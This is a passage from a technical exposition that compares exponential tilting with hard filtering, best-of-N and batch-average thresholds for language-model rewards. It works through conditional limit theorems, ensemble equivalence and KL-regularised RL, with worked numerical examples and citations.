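Suppose we condition sixteen independent standard normal parts on their average being at least 1. Their sum divided by 4 is a standard normal variable before conditioning, and the average is at least 1 exactly when this variable is at least 4, so the event is exactly as rare as a single reward of at least 4. Conditioning on the event and tilting every part by λ = 1 both reweight the sixteen parts by a function of their sum alone. By the argument about equal odds, the relative entropy between the two joint distributions therefore equals that for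 the single reward at t = 4, which is 1.458 nats.

Here, however, sixteen parts share the total of 1.458 nats, so by superadditivity each part's own distribution is at most 1.458/16 = 0.091 nats from the tilt. Given the condition, one part has mean 1.06 and variance 0.94, compared with 1 and 1 under the tilt. The single reward has mean 4.23 and variance 0.05, compared with 4 and 1. With 64 parts, the matching single threshold is 8, and the total rises to 2.043 nats, but each part's share falls to at most 0.032 nats.

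### An exponential reward

How truncation and tilting affect the variance depends on the reward's distribution. For a standard normal reward, truncation reduces the variance and tilting preserves it. For an exponential reward with mean 1, where P(r ≥ x) = exp(−x), truncation preserves the variance and tilting increases it. The exponential distribution is memoryless, so given that the reward is at least t, the excess over t is again exponential with mean 1. Truncation at t therefore shifts the distribution up by t, giving it mean t + 1 and variance 1. The KL divergence of the truncated distribution from the original is t nats.

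Tilting the density exp(−r) by exp(λr) rescales it to another exponential density, with mean 1/(1 − λ), provided that λ < 1. For λ ≥ 1, the normalizing constant Z is infinite, so no tilt exists. The tilted density with mean μ has variance μ², and its KL divergence from the original is μ − 1 − log μ nats.

At t = 3, the truncation has mean 4, variance 1 and minimum 3. The tilt with the same mean has variance 16, and 53% of its outputs have rewards below 3. The KL divergence from the base distribution is 3 nats for the truncation and 1.614 nats for the tilt. The difference of 1.386 nats is the KL divergence of the truncation from the tilt. For a general threshold t, this difference is log(1 + t), which again grows without limit as t increases.

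### A reward of 0 or 1

A verifier's reward removes one of the two sources of disagreement. All correct outputs have the same reward, so the tilt cannot change their odds, and D(T||Q⁺) is zero. If the tilt produces a correct output with probability μ, it is just a mixture:

Q = μ T + (1 − μ) W,

where T is the reference policy restricted to correct outputs, also called the filtered model, and W is the reference policy restricted to wrong ones. The same is true of any method that reweights outputs by this reward alone. The methods can differ only in μ.

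Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, derives closed formulas for this case. Let p be the probability of a correct output under P, strictly between 0 and 1. Then

λ = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − p)/p),

D(Q||P) = μ log(μ/p) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − p)).

As μ approaches 1, λ grows without bound, but the KL divergence from the starting policy approaches −log p, its value for the truncation. For a policy that starts at p = 0.1, reaching 90% accuracy requires λ = 4.39 and gives a divergence of 1.76 nats, compared with 2.30 nats for perfect accuracy. A policy that starts at p = 0.5 needs only λ = 2.20 to reach 90%. Dymetman therefore recommends that developers specify the accuracy they want instead of β, since the same β produces different accuracies for different starting models.

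As μ approaches 1, D(T||Q) = −log μ tends to zero, but D(Q||T) remains infinite for every finite λ.

### Training towards the filtered model

Dymetman starts by noting that expected reward alone gives no reason to prefer the filtered model, because every distribution over correct outputs has an expected reward of 1, including one that always repeats the same answer. With a KL penalty of weight β, the objective ranks the filtered model above any other given distribution when β is positive and small enough, but this preference disappears at β = 0.

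This ranking covers all distributions, but a network can represent only some of them. Dymetman gives an example with sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three. The verifier accepts a sequence if its first and last tokens match, which happens about 35% of the time under the reference policy. The trainable policies choose the third token based only on the second, so none of them can reproduce the filtered model. At λ = 5, the optimised policy puts 97% of its probability on the three sequences that repeat one token throughout, and at λ = 10 it puts 97% on a single sequence. At large λ, the probabilities that the optimised policy and the filtered model assign to an event differ by up to about 0.67, although another policy in the same family differs from the filtered model by at most about 0.37.

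The infinite relative entropy also limits the choice of training objective. Minimising D(R||T) directly is impossible for a standard language model, which gives every output some probability. Filtered fine-tuning minimises D(T||R) instead. Kruszewski and colleagues trained policies with a family of divergences between these two, indexed by α. They used a seven-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. At α = 0.25, closer to D(T||R), the trained model solved the most test problems when it had 256 attempts at each. With α close to 1, it matched the single-attempt accuracy of standard RL methods.

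One of those methods, GRPO without a KL penalty, started well ahead of the untrained model but was behind it at 16 attempts per problem. On one problem, 16 samples from the GRPO model were identical.

GX-Chen and colleagues agree with Kruszewski and colleagues on the mathematics, but the former blame such losses of diversity on the target distribution and the latter blame the divergence used to approximate it. If P already gives one correct answer much more probability than the others, the filtered model does too. Whether that is a fault depends on whether one wants to preserve P's diversity or exceed it. But the target cannot explain why a trained model solves fewer problems than P when both get many attempts. Every tilt with λ > 0 raises the probability of success on every problem that P sometimes solves and sometimes fails, so the tilted model would do better than P at any number of attempts.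 That loss must come from the training or from what the network can represent.

Some recent methods take the filtered current policy as the target, instead of the filtered original model. If the current policy succeeds with probability q, its relative entropy from its own filtered version is −log q, as for any truncation. Huang and colleagues point out that reducing this quantity amounts to maximising log q, the objective that *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduced as MaxRL, whereas ordinary RL maximises q. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the MaxRL gradient is the ordinary one divided by q, so a prompt with a success rate of 1% gets 100 times the weight it has in ordinary RL. The MaxRL objective can also be expanded as log q = −[(1 − q) + (1 − q)²/2 + (1 − q)³/3 + …]. Since 1 − (1 − q)^k is the probability of at least one success in k attempts,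 MaxRL rewards success at every number of attempts k, with weight 1/k, while ordinary RL keeps only the first term.

*RL's Razor* (2025) describes RL with a 0/1 reward as alternating between filtering the current policy and fitting the network to the result. If every fit were perfect, the odds among correct answers would never change, and filtering the current policy would always give the same distribution as filtering P. Huang and colleagues show why these odds drift in practice. Each update uses a finite sample, which by chance over-represents some answers, and the next update samples from the altered policy. To isolate this effect, they give every sample a reward of 1. The updates then average zero, but under a concavity condition the policy's expected entropy still falls. It also falls when every sample has a reward of −1. They propose penalizing changes in the distribution among correct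 answers, which leaves the policy free to become more accurate.

### When best-of-N equals a tilt

The argument from excluded outputs does not apply to best-of-N, which can return any output that P can produce. With a 0/1 reward and ties broken at random, best-of-N is always a tilt. It succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N and preserves the odds within each reward level, so it matches the mixture above. For p = 0.1 and N = 10, the success probability is 0.651 and the corresponding λ is 2.82.

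The long-sequence theorems that compare best-of-N with the tilt require many tokens. For a single part, Balasundaram and Rameshwar ask when the two are exactly equal, assuming that different draws never have the same reward. Let F(l) be the probability under P that the reward is at most l. Best-of-N multiplies the density at reward l by N F(l)^(N−1), as in the first section, and the tilt multiplies it by exp(λl)/Z. If the two distributions are equal, then

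N F(l)^(N−1) = exp(λl)/Z.

Solving for F gives

F(l) = exp(λ(l − b)/(N − 1)) for l ≤ b, where b = log(NZ)/λ.

At l = b this reaches 1, so b is the highest possible reward. Exact equality therefore holds if and only if b minus the reward is exponentially distributed with mean (N − 1)/λ.

The converse starts from an exponential shortfall. The best of N draws has the smallest of N independent shortfalls, which is also exponential, with a mean N times smaller. Tilting also keeps the shortfall exponential and reduces its mean. The two means are equal when λ is N − 1 divided by the original mean shortfall. The same reward distribution therefore works for every N, with a different λ for each.

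With a normal reward, the relative entropy from best-of-N to its closest tilt is 0.106 nats at N = 4, 0.219 at N = 10 and 0.471 at N = 100. Best-of-10 has an expected reward of 1.54, about the same as the truncation at t = 1, but the truncation is 0.678 nats from its closest tilt. Best-of-N is closer to the tilts because it selects more softly than a threshold does. The same is true for the four-output policy, where best-of-4 is 0.027 nats from a tilt, compared with 0.295 for the truncation.

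A language model has finitely many outputs of a given length, so a continuous reward can only be an approximation. Balasundaram and Rameshwar work out one discrete case. They take a vocabulary of d equally likely tokens, numbered 1 to d, and give token i the reward b + ((N − 1)/λ) log(i/d), which imitates the capped exponential. The tilt then gives token i a probability proportional to i^(N−1), and best-of-N gives it one proportional to i^N − (i − 1)^N. For N ≥ 4, the relative entropy from best-of-N to the tilt is

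N/(8(N − 2)d²), plus terms of order 1/d³.

For N = 4 and d = 10, the leading term of the gap is 0.0025 nats and the exact gap is 0.0018 nats. Doubling a large vocabulary cuts the gap to about a quarter, but this rate depends on the chosen reward. If the d tokens had rewards spaced like a normal distribution, the gap at N = 4 would approach 0.106 nats rather than zero as d grew.

Yang and colleagues numerically compared best-of-N with the tilt on a single part, using random reference distributions and random rewards. Each reward was the log probability of the token under a second random distribution. For alphabets of more than 1,000 tokens, the relative entropy between best-of-N and the tilt never exceeded 0.01 nats at any N up to 1,000. For alphabets of fewer than ten tokens, it stayed below 0.5 nats.

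How much this shows depends on how one draws the second distribution. Suppose we draw each token's weight uniformly between 0 and 1, then normalise the weights. Minus the logarithm of a uniform variable is exponential, so the rewards follow a capped exponential apart from sampling noise. The theorem then predicts a gap near zero, as long as N is small compared with the alphabet. But with exponential weights, which make all distributions over the alphabet equally likely, the distance from best-of-N to the closest tilt at N = 10 tends to 0.11 nats as the alphabet grows. With log-normal weights, it tends to 0.22 nats. A large alphabet is therefore not enough to make best-of-N a good substitute for the tilt. The shape of the reward distribution also matters, and for a real reward model one would have to measure it.

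A fixed threshold does not produce a tilt, even with the ideal reward for best-of-N. With that reward, a capped exponential, a filter that keeps the top tenth of outputs is 0.29 nats from the closest tilt. As the threshold rises towards the cap, the kept rewards become almost uniform between the threshold and the cap, while every tilt remains exponential. The distance to the closest tilt approaches 1 − log 2, or about 0.31 nats.

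## A threshold on the average reward of a batch gives a tilt

The reward function and threshold stay the same, but the filter now checks the average reward of a batch of n outputs drawn independently from P for one prompt. If the average is at least t, the filter keeps the whole batch. Otherwise it discards the whole batch and another is drawn. The conditional limit theorem now applies, with whole outputs as the parts and r as the value v. As n grows, the distribution of each output in a kept batch tends to the exponential tilt of P whose expected reward is t.

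The tokens within an output can depend on one another in any way, and the reward can be any function of the complete text. The theorem requires independence only between outputs, and outputs drawn separately are independent. Yu proves it for parts that take values in very general spaces, so a part can be a text as well as a number. The conditions on the threshold and on the tail of the reward distribution still apply.

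### The normal reward again

The table describes one output from a kept batch, for the standard normal reward with t = 1. Its fifth column gives the relative entropy of the whole kept batch to n independent draws from P, divided by n.

| Outputs per batch | Mean reward | Variance | Share below 1 | Relative entropy per output (nats) | Batches drawn for each one kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.525 | 0.199 | 0 | 1.841 | 6.3 |
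| 4 | 1.187 | 0.779 | 42% | 0.946 | 44 |
| 16 | 1.056 | 0.940 | 48% | 0.648 | 32,000 |
| 64 | 1.015 | 0.985 | 49% | 0.547 | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ |
| Limit (tilt with λ = 1) | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | |

Each reward is the batch average plus that output's deviation from it. For independent normal rewards, the deviations are independent of the average, so the filter changes the distribution of the average but not of the deviations. A deviation has variance 1 − 1/n, which is zero when the batch has one output, so the filter then acts on the entire reward. With 64 outputs, almost all of an output's variation is deviation, which the filter does not change, so the variance recovers.

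The last column shows that this is an impractical way to produce a tilt. Finding the tilt directly takes much less computation. Khalifa and colleagues draw one sample of outputs from the original model, weight each output by the exponential factor, and adjust λ until the weighted average reaches the target.

When a verifier gives a correct answer a reward of 1 and a wrong answer 0, any threshold above 0 and up to 1 on a single output requires a correct answer. A threshold of 0.9 on the average of a large batch allows one answer in ten to be wrong. In the limit, each output follows the tilted distribution whose accuracy is 90%. The two filters agree at the maximum threshold, t = 1, which the theorem excludes, because every answer must then be correct.

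### The same target as RL with a KL budget

RL with a KL budget also maximizes an average, the expected reward, so two equally likely outputs with rewards 0 and 2 count the same as two with reward 1. In the batch filter, too, a high reward can make up for a low one. For the normal reward, a budget of 0.5 nats gives the tilt with λ = 1, which is also the limit for the batch filter. Neither the budgeted policy nor the batch filter guarantees anything about a single output.

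The one remaining difference at finite n is that a policy draws its outputs independently, while in a kept batch a low reward makes high rewards elsewhere in the batch more likely. For batches of 16, this dependence accounts for 0.089 of the 0.648 nats per output, and the change in each output's own distribution accounts for the other 0.559.

The distribution of an output from a kept batch of 16 is very close to the RL optimum. Yang and colleagues prove that if a policy stays within the budget and its expected reward is within ε of the best possible, its relative entropy to the optimal tilt is at most λε. The best expected reward for 0.559 nats is 1.0573, and an output from a kept batch has an average reward of 1.0564, so the relative entropy is at most about 0.001 nats.

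### More than one prompt

Suppose half of each batch answers one prompt and half answers another. Under P, rewards for both prompts are normal with mean 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for the narrow prompt and 2 for the wide one. If the filter requires the overall average reward to be at least t, both prompts get the same λ.

To prove this, we pair each output for the narrow prompt with one for the wide prompt and treat the pair as a single part whose value is the sum of the two rewards. The pairs are independent and have the same distribution, so the theorem applies. In the limit, conditioning on the threshold multiplies the probability of a pair by exp(λ(r + r′))/Z. The numerator is the product of exp(λr) and exp(λr′), so each prompt gets its own tilt, with the same λ.

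RL with a KL penalty has the same solution when the objective averages the reward and the penalty over prompts. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) shows that the tilt then has strength 1/β for every prompt, and only the normalising constant Z differs.

If each prompt's average has its own threshold, the outputs form two separate batches, each with its own λ. The table compares these conditions with a threshold on every output, all at t = 1. The first two rows give the limits for large batches.

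| What must be at least 1 | λ, narrow | λ, wide | Mean reward, narrow | Mean reward, wide | Average relative entropy to P (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The overall average | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.200 |
| Each prompt's average | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.313 |
| Every output | none | none | 1.53 | 2.28 | 1.508 |

A common λ raises the expected reward most on the prompts where the reward varies most. According to *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), the gain in expected reward on every prompt equals β times the sum of D(Q||P) and D(P||Q). Here β = 2.5, and each divergence is 0.08 nats for the narrow prompt and 0.32 for the wide one, so the gains are 0.4 and 1.6. This split makes sense if a point of reward is worth the same on both prompts, but not if the reward model just uses a wider range of scores for one of them.

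A KL budget can likewise be set for each prompt or shared across prompts. Yang and colleagues set it for each prompt, so λ depends on the prompt. With 0.2 nats for each, λ is 0.63 for the narrow prompt and 0.32 for the wide one, and the overall expected reward is 0.95. With a shared budget averaging 0.2 nats, the expected reward is 1. When researchers plot reward against KL divergence to compare methods, they usually average both over prompts, and by that measure a common λ is optimal.

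This analysis assumes a fixed mix of prompts. If each batch also draws its prompts at random, the filter selects for batches with more wide prompts, which reach a high average more easily. In the limit, 55% of the prompts in kept batches are wide instead of 50%, and the common λ falls to 0.376. RL averages over a fixed distribution of prompts, so a fixed mix is the right comparison.

### Outputs per constraint

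If each prompt has m samples and a threshold on their average, the filter acts on each prompt independently. For normal rewards with t = 1, the first table therefore applies with m in place of n. With four samples per prompt, each output's reward has a variance of 0.78, whether there are ten prompts or a million. With one sample per prompt, every output follows a truncated distribution. How close an output's distribution is to a tilt depends on how many outputs share its constraint, so adding prompts with their own constraints does not bring it closer.

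When a batch must satisfy a fixed number of constraints, each on the average of a bounded quantity, the limit is a tilt with one multiplier per constraint (Nam, 2018, *Large deviations and localization of the microcanonical ensembles given by multiple constraints*). Unbounded quantities can behave differently. Nam describes a result of Chatterjee's for positive numbers chosen uniformly, subject to an average of 1 and an average square of b. If b is above 2, the limit for one number is the exponential distribution with mean 1, whose average square is only 2. A few very large numbers raise the batch's average square to b, and the constraint on the average square has no effect on the limit.

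A condition on every output can be combined with a condition on an average, as in the sports example from Khalifa and colleagues. Their general solution truncates P by multiplying it by an indicator that removes the forbidden outputs, then tilts the result by multiplying it by an exponential factor for the averages.

### When the number of constraints grows

Statistical physicists study the same contrast between the microcanonical and canonical ensembles. In the microcanonical ensemble, every configuration satisfies the constraints exactly, so it corresponds to a hard filter, except that it fixes a value instead of setting a minimum. In the canonical ensemble, the constraints hold only on average, and the probabilities contain an exponential factor. Physicists call the ensembles equivalent if the relative entropy of the microcanonical to the canonical, divided by the number of units in the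 system, tends to zero as the system grows.

Squartini, de Mol and colleagues (2015), in *Breaking of ensemble equivalence in networks*, tested this on random networks. When they fixed only the total number of links, the relative entropy grew like the logarithm of the network's size, and the ensembles were equivalent. Equivalence failed when they fixed the number of links at every node, and the relative entropy then grew at least in proportion to the number of nodes. The number of constraints was enough to break equivalence, since it also failed in networks with two kinds of node, where the constrained nodes link only to the other kind and do not interact with one another. Physicists had usually attributed such failures to long-range interactions.

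Zhang and Garlaschelli (2021), in *Strong ensemble nonequivalence in systems with local constraints*, extend the result to tables of numbers with n rows and m columns. Their simplest case, with entries of 0 or 1, fits a verifier: each row can stand for a prompt, each column for a sample, and each entry for a verdict. Take 1,000 prompts with four samples each, and compare two hard constraints:

- **One total.** Exactly 2,000 of the 4,000 answers are correct. The relative entropy to the canonical ensemble is 4.4 nats in all, or 0.001 per answer.
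- **One total per prompt.** Exactly two of the four answers to each prompt are correct. The relative entropy is 981 nats in all, or 0.245 per answer.

The canonical ensemble is the same in both cases, with every answer independently correct half the time. Its entropy is 2,773 nats, so the gap under separate totals is 35% of the entropy. This fraction is the same for any number of prompts. Zhang and Garlaschelli call nonequivalence strong when the fraction stays above zero as rows are added, which happens when m stays finite. As m increases, the fraction falls roughly like log(2πm)/m. With 100 samples per prompt and 50 correct, it is 3.7%.

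Whether equivalence fails at large m depends on whether the gap is measured per prompt or per answer. The gap per prompt grows from 0.98 nats at four samples to 2.53 at 100, so equivalence remains broken by the physicists' criterion, while the gap per answer falls from 0.245 to 0.025 nats. The per-answer gap is the relevant one for the conditional limit theorem because it bounds the average distance of a single answer's distribution from the tilt. *Ensemble equivalence and asymptotic equipartition property in information theory* (Li and Zhang, 2023) takes the opposite limit, in which the number of rows is fixed and their length grows. In that limit, the ensembles are equivalent by the physicists' criterion too.

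Two ensembles can also be nonequivalent when single answers have the same distribution under both. In the example with two correct answers out of four, each answer is correct with probability one half under either ensemble, and the ensembles differ only in the dependence between answers. Four correct answers to one prompt never occur under the hard constraint, but they occur one time in sixteen under the canonical ensemble. With a threshold on graded rewards, the single-output distributions differ too, as in the normal example with four outputs per batch.

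The gap between the ensembles grows as the number of constraints rises from one to one per unit. Roccaverde (2018), in *Is breaking of ensemble equivalence monotone in the number of constraints?*, fixes how many links each of k nodes has in a network of n nodes. In dense networks, the gap, measured by relative entropy, grows like k log n, and constraining another node never reduces it. Each constraint covers n − 1 possible links, so even with all n nodes constrained, the gap per possible link tends to zero.

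## How many parts are enough, and which distributions converge

The claim that conditioning on a high average is "equivalent" to an exponential tilt can mean three different things. Suppose that an output consists of n independent parts and that a filter keeps it if the average of their values is at least t. As before, Tₙ is the joint distribution of the parts of a kept output, and Qⁿ is that of n independent draws from the tilt with mean t. The claim could then mean any of the following:

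- The distribution of one part, or of a small block of parts, tends to the tilted one.
- The relative entropy per part, D(Tₙ||Qⁿ)/n, tends to zero.
- The distribution of the whole output converges, so that D(Tₙ||Qⁿ) itself tends to zero.

The theorem's proof showed that the distributions of a single part and of a block of fixed length converge, and that the distribution of the whole output does not. It left open how large the gap for the whole output becomes and how long a block can be before convergence fails. In a language model, the frequency of a token depends only on the distribution of single parts, but the reward of an output depends on all its parts together.

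### One hundred normal parts

Let the parts be standard normal and t = 1, so that λ = 1 and the tilt is normal with mean 1 and variance 1. The sum S of the n values then has variance n, and the filter keeps an output when S ≥ n. The log ratio of Qⁿ to Pⁿ is λS − n log Z, so for any distribution of the parts

D(Tₙ||Qⁿ) = −log P(Aₙ) − n D(Q||P) − λ(E[S given Aₙ] − nt).

The first two terms make up the total excess from the theorem's proof. The last term subtracts λ times the average overshoot, the amount by which the sum of a kept output exceeds the threshold. For n = 100, this gives 53.23 − 50 − 0.98 = 2.25 nats.

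The table also gives the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.

| Parts | Relative entropy, whole output (nats) | The same, per part | Relative entropy, one part's own distribution | Total variation, whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| 10 | 1.29 | 0.129 | 0.0060 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 2.25 | 0.023 | 0.00007 | 0.84 |
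| 1,000 | 3.38 | 0.0034 | 0.0000007 | 0.93 |

With 100 parts, each part's own distribution is almost exactly the tilt, and nearly all of the 2.25 nats comes from the dependence between parts. This dependence makes the number of parts with values above 1 vary less in kept outputs than under the tilt. The count's standard deviation is 3.0 in kept outputs and 5 under the tilt, while its mean is nearly the same (50.4 and 50).

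When the total variation distance is near 1, a single complete output is usually enough to tell which distribution produced it. The best test uses the output's sum. With 100 parts, the sum lies between 100 and 103.2 with probability 96% for a kept output, but only 13% for an output drawn from the tilted distribution.

Under the tilt, the sum S is normal with mean n and standard deviation √n. Kept outputs have sums of at least n, and just above n the density of these sums falls almost exactly like exp(−(S − n)). The overshoot S − n is therefore close to an exponential variable with mean 1, however many parts there are, so the kept sums stay near the threshold even as the tilted sums spread out with n.

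The size of the gap follows from these two shapes. Across the thin layer, the tilted density is nearly constant at 1/√(2πn). The average log density of an exponential variable with mean 1 is −1, so the relative entropy is approximately

½ log(2πn) − 1.

This formula gives 2.22 nats for n = 100. For n = 10 it gives 1.07, while the exact value is 1.29, and for n = 1 it is slightly negative, so it is useful only for large n. The same shapes imply that the total variation distance tends to 1, because the overshoot is between 0 and ½ log(2πn) with probability close to 1 − 1/√(2πn) in a kept output, but with probability about ½ log(2πn)/√(2πn) under the tilt.

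The relative entropy for the whole output grows because the required average stays fixed as parts are added, which makes the event rarer. If the threshold instead stays at four standard deviations of the total, the relative entropy stays at 1.46 nats, as in the earlier comparison of sixteen normal parts with one. Dividing the same normal reward among more tokens therefore does not bring the distribution of complete outputs closer to a tilt.

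### The gap for other distributions

For parts that are not normal, the starting point is an exact formula:

P(Aₙ) = exp(−n D(Q||P)) × E[exp(−λ(S − nt)); S ≥ nt],

where the expectation is under Qⁿ and sums below nt contribute zero. The first factor is the exponential bound from Cramér's theorem. In the second, only sums within a few multiples of 1/λ above the threshold matter. Let σ² be the variance of a part's value under Q. By the central limit theorem, the density of S near nt is about 1/(σ√(2πn)), and multiplying by the width 1/λ gives

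P(Aₙ) ≈ exp(−n D(Q||P)) / √(2πnV), where V = λ²σ².

Yu proves that the ratio of the two sides tends to 1 (the strong Cramér theorem) and interprets V as the variance of log(Q/P) under Q. The strong Sanov theorem extends this to other convex conditions on the empirical distribution. For any such condition, the right-hand side is an asymptotic upper bound on the probability. The two are asymptotically equal if the condition admits every distribution near Q on the far side of a flat boundary through Q, as a threshold on an average does.

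The average overshoot tends to 1/λ, so the general version of the gap is

D(Tₙ||Qⁿ) ≈ ½ log(2πnV) − 1.

These formulas assume the values do not all lie on an evenly spaced grid. For a grid with spacing d, and a threshold the sum can equal exactly, Yu's estimate of the probability has an extra factor λd/(1 − exp(−λd)). For a fair die with t = 4.5, this factor is 1.20. The probability that 100 rolls average at least 4.5 is then about 1.5 in a billion, a twelfth of the exponential bound. The joint distribution of the 100 rolls is about 1.7 nats from the tilt, or 0.017 per roll.

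Since n appears only in the product nV, a large number of parts is not enough when V is very small. For example, with 1,000 equal normal tokens and a filter that keeps the 16% of outputs more than one standard deviation above the mean, nV is 1. The average reward of a kept output is 1.53 standard deviations above the mean, so each token's mean moves about 50% farther than the tilt with mean t predicts. The error per token is tiny in absolute terms, but the filter has to be much more selective for it to be small relative to the change.

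### Blocks of parts

A single token tends to the tilt and the whole output does not, so the convergence must fail at some block length in between.

Cattiaux and Gozlan (2002), in *Deviations lower bounds and conditional principles*, use a general bound from Dembo and Zeitouni's textbook on large deviations. It divides the total excess equally among the blocks, as in the earlier argument for blocks of ten. With the estimate above, the bound for a block of k parts is about (k/2n) log(2πnV), which tends to zero if k grows more slowly than n/log n. The bound is far from tight because it does not subtract the dependence between blocks. For one part out of 100 in the normal example, it gives 0.032 nats, while the true value is 0.00007.

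Exact answers are available for normal parts if we condition on S = nt instead of S ≥ nt. The sum of a block of k parts then has the same mean as under the tilt, but its variance is smaller by the factor 1 − f, where f = k/n is the fraction of the output that the block covers. Blocks with equal sums keep their odds, so the change in the distribution of the sum accounts for the whole difference. The relative entropy of the block to the tilt is

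½(−log(1 − f) − f).

| Fraction of the output in the block | Relative entropy to the tilt (nats) | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00003 | 0.002 |
| 10% | 0.0027 | 0.025 |
| 50% | 0.097 | 0.17 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 99% | 1.81 | 0.80 |

The total variation distance between the joint distribution of k parts out of n and the tilted distribution depends only on the fraction k/n. Ten parts out of 1,000 are therefore as close to the tilted distribution as 1,000 parts out of 100,000. When k/n is small, the distance is about 0.24 k/n.

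Diaconis and Freedman (1988), in *Conditional limit theorems for exponential families*, proved that the error is of order k/n for a wide class of distributions when conditioning on an exact sum. Rabenoro (2017), in *Asymptotic distribution of independent random vectors given their sum*, restates the theorem as holding uniformly in t, under regularity conditions, for independent, identically distributed real values with a density.

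Conditioning on a threshold instead of an exact sum lets the total overshoot, and each block receives a share of the overshoot in proportion to its length. For a single part, this adds an error of the same order as the error with the exact sum. In the example with 100 normal parts, the total variation distance for one part is about 0.004 with the threshold and 0.002 with the exact sum. For a block that covers a fixed fraction of a long output, the overshoot is negligible compared with the spread of the block's sum, so the limits in the table still hold.

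*Refinements of the Gibbs conditioning principle* (Dembo and Zeitouni, 1996) extended the principle to blocks whose length k grows with n, provided that k/n tends to zero. According to *A Conditional limit theorem for independent random variables* (Rabenoro, 2018), it also explains why this condition is necessary. The normal example shows why, because half of the output stays 0.097 nats from the tilt however long the output is.

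The same limit applies well beyond normal parts. Broniatowski and Caron (2012), in *Long runs under a conditional limit distribution*, show that, given an exact sum, the density of a block is approximately its tilted density times

√(n/(n − k)) exp(−d²/(2σ²(n − k))),

where d is the difference between the block's sum and its expected value kt. This factor is the exact ratio in the normal case. For long blocks, the central limit theorem makes d nearly normal under the tilt, so the total variation distances in the table are also the limits for other parts with smooth densities.

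### What replaces a fixed tilt

Broniatowski and Caron also describe the distribution of a long block. Suppose the first i parts sum to s. The other n − i parts must then sum to nt − s, so the next part approximately follows the tilted distribution whose mean is (nt − s)/(n − i), with small corrections to its location and variance. The strength of the tilt therefore changes from part to part.

In the normal example with n = 100, if the first 50 parts sum to 60, the other 50 need to average only 0.8, so λ falls from 1 to 0.8. If the first 50 sum to 40, λ rises to 1.2. These adjustments keep the final sum near 100. Under Qⁿ, λ stays at 1 whatever the earlier parts sum to. An RL policy that maximises an additive reward with a KL penalty also keeps the same tilt throughout when the reference policy's tokens are independent, even after an unusually high reward in the first half.

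When the parts are normal, Broniatowski and Caron's description is exact for the first n − 1 parts, and the sum then determines the last one. For 1,000 exponential parts, they report that the relative error in the density of the first 800 stays below 100% on typical sequences, which is small for a density in 800 dimensions.

In some related models, drawing λ at random once per output repairs the fixed tilt. *Propagation of chaos and residual dependence in Gibbs measures on finite sets* (Jalowy, Kabluchko and Löwe, 2024) studies systems in which the probability of a configuration depends only on how often each value occurs. Blocks much shorter than the system behave as independent draws, but blocks that cover a fixed fraction of it do not. A mixture of independent sequences nevertheless approximates the entire system so well that the total relative entropy tends to zero. One example is the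 Curie–Weiss model of a magnet at high temperature, where each of the N units is +1 or −1 and units are more likely to agree than to differ. The mixture there varies the probability of +1 by an amount of order 1/√N.

No such mixture can reproduce the effect of a threshold. A random λ raises or lowers all the parts of an output together, so it makes them positively correlated and widens the distribution of their sum, whereas conditioning makes them negatively correlated and narrows that distribution.

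### Unequal parts

So far every part has contributed equally to the variation of the sum. For independent parts with different distributions, the distribution of one part given that the sum is at least b is proportional to

P(x) × (probability that the other parts sum to at least b − v(x)).

The second factor is the weight the filter gives to each outcome of this part. If the other parts do not vary, the weight is 0 below some value of v(x) and 1 above it, so the part's distribution is truncated. If the other parts together vary much more than this one, the weight is close to an exponential over the values this part is likely to take, so the distribution is approximately tilted. A part of intermediate size has a distribution between these two.

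Normal parts show how the change happens. Let one part have mean 0 and variance σ², and let the others have total mean 0 and total variance R. Given that the sum is exactly b, the weight on the value x is proportional to

exp(−(b − x)²/(2R)), which is proportional to exp(bx/R) × exp(−x²/(2R)).

The first factor is an exponential tilt, and the second makes the distribution narrower. Multiplying by the original normal density adds the reciprocals of the variances, 1/σ² + 1/R, so the new variance is

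σ²R/(σ² + R) = (1 − s)σ², where s = σ²/(σ² + R).

Here s is the part's share of the total variance. The new mean, sb, equals the mean under the tilt with λ = b/(σ² + R), but the variances differ by a factor of 1 − s.

The relative entropy of the part to its tilt is ½(−log(1 − s) − s), where s is the part's share of the variance. This is the formula for a block with f replaced by s, so the table for blocks also applies to single parts of unequal size. A part with a tenth of the variance is 0.0027 nats from its tilt, however many other parts supply the rest.

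If a part has a share s of the total variance, we can call 1/s its effective number of parts. This number is n when all n parts have equal variance. A part with a quarter of the total variance has an effective number of 4 and behaves like one of four equal parts.

### Infinitely many parts may not be enough

In Cator and Ferrari's normal counterexample, the variances have a finite sum, so the effective number of parts stays bounded. For example, if the variances are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, they add up to 2. The later variances together never exceed the first, so the first part always has at least half the total variance, and the effective number of parts is at most 2. Suppose the threshold is the expected sum under the tilt with λ = 1. Conditional on the sum exceeding this threshold, the first part has mean 1.32 and variance 0.58 in the limit, whereas the tilt gives it mean 1 and variance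 1.

Cator and Ferrari's theorem excludes such cases by requiring that, for every small ε, the total relative entropy of the tilt with strength λ to the tilts with strengths λ + ε and λ − ε grow without limit as parts are added. In other words, with enough parts, observing the sum must make it possible to tell λ from any other strength. For normal variables this relative entropy is ½ε² times the total variance, so the condition holds exactly when the total variance is infinite. For other distributions, infinite total variance is often enough, but not always.

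The proof bounds the conditioned parts above and below in stochastic order, where the larger variable is at least as likely to exceed any given level. The conditioned parts under the original distribution are no larger than the parts under a slightly stronger tilt, conditioned on the same event. Under that tilt, the sum exceeds the threshold with probability tending to 1, so the conditioning has almost no effect. The conditioned parts are also no smaller than the parts under a slightly weaker tilt, where the sum almost certainly falls below the threshold. As both tilts approach λ, only one limit is possible.

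The comparisons depend on log-concavity. Efron proved that conditioning independent log-concave parts on a larger total makes them stochastically larger. Without log-concavity, a larger total can make some parts smaller. The theorem holds for any fixed number of parts but gives no rate of convergence.

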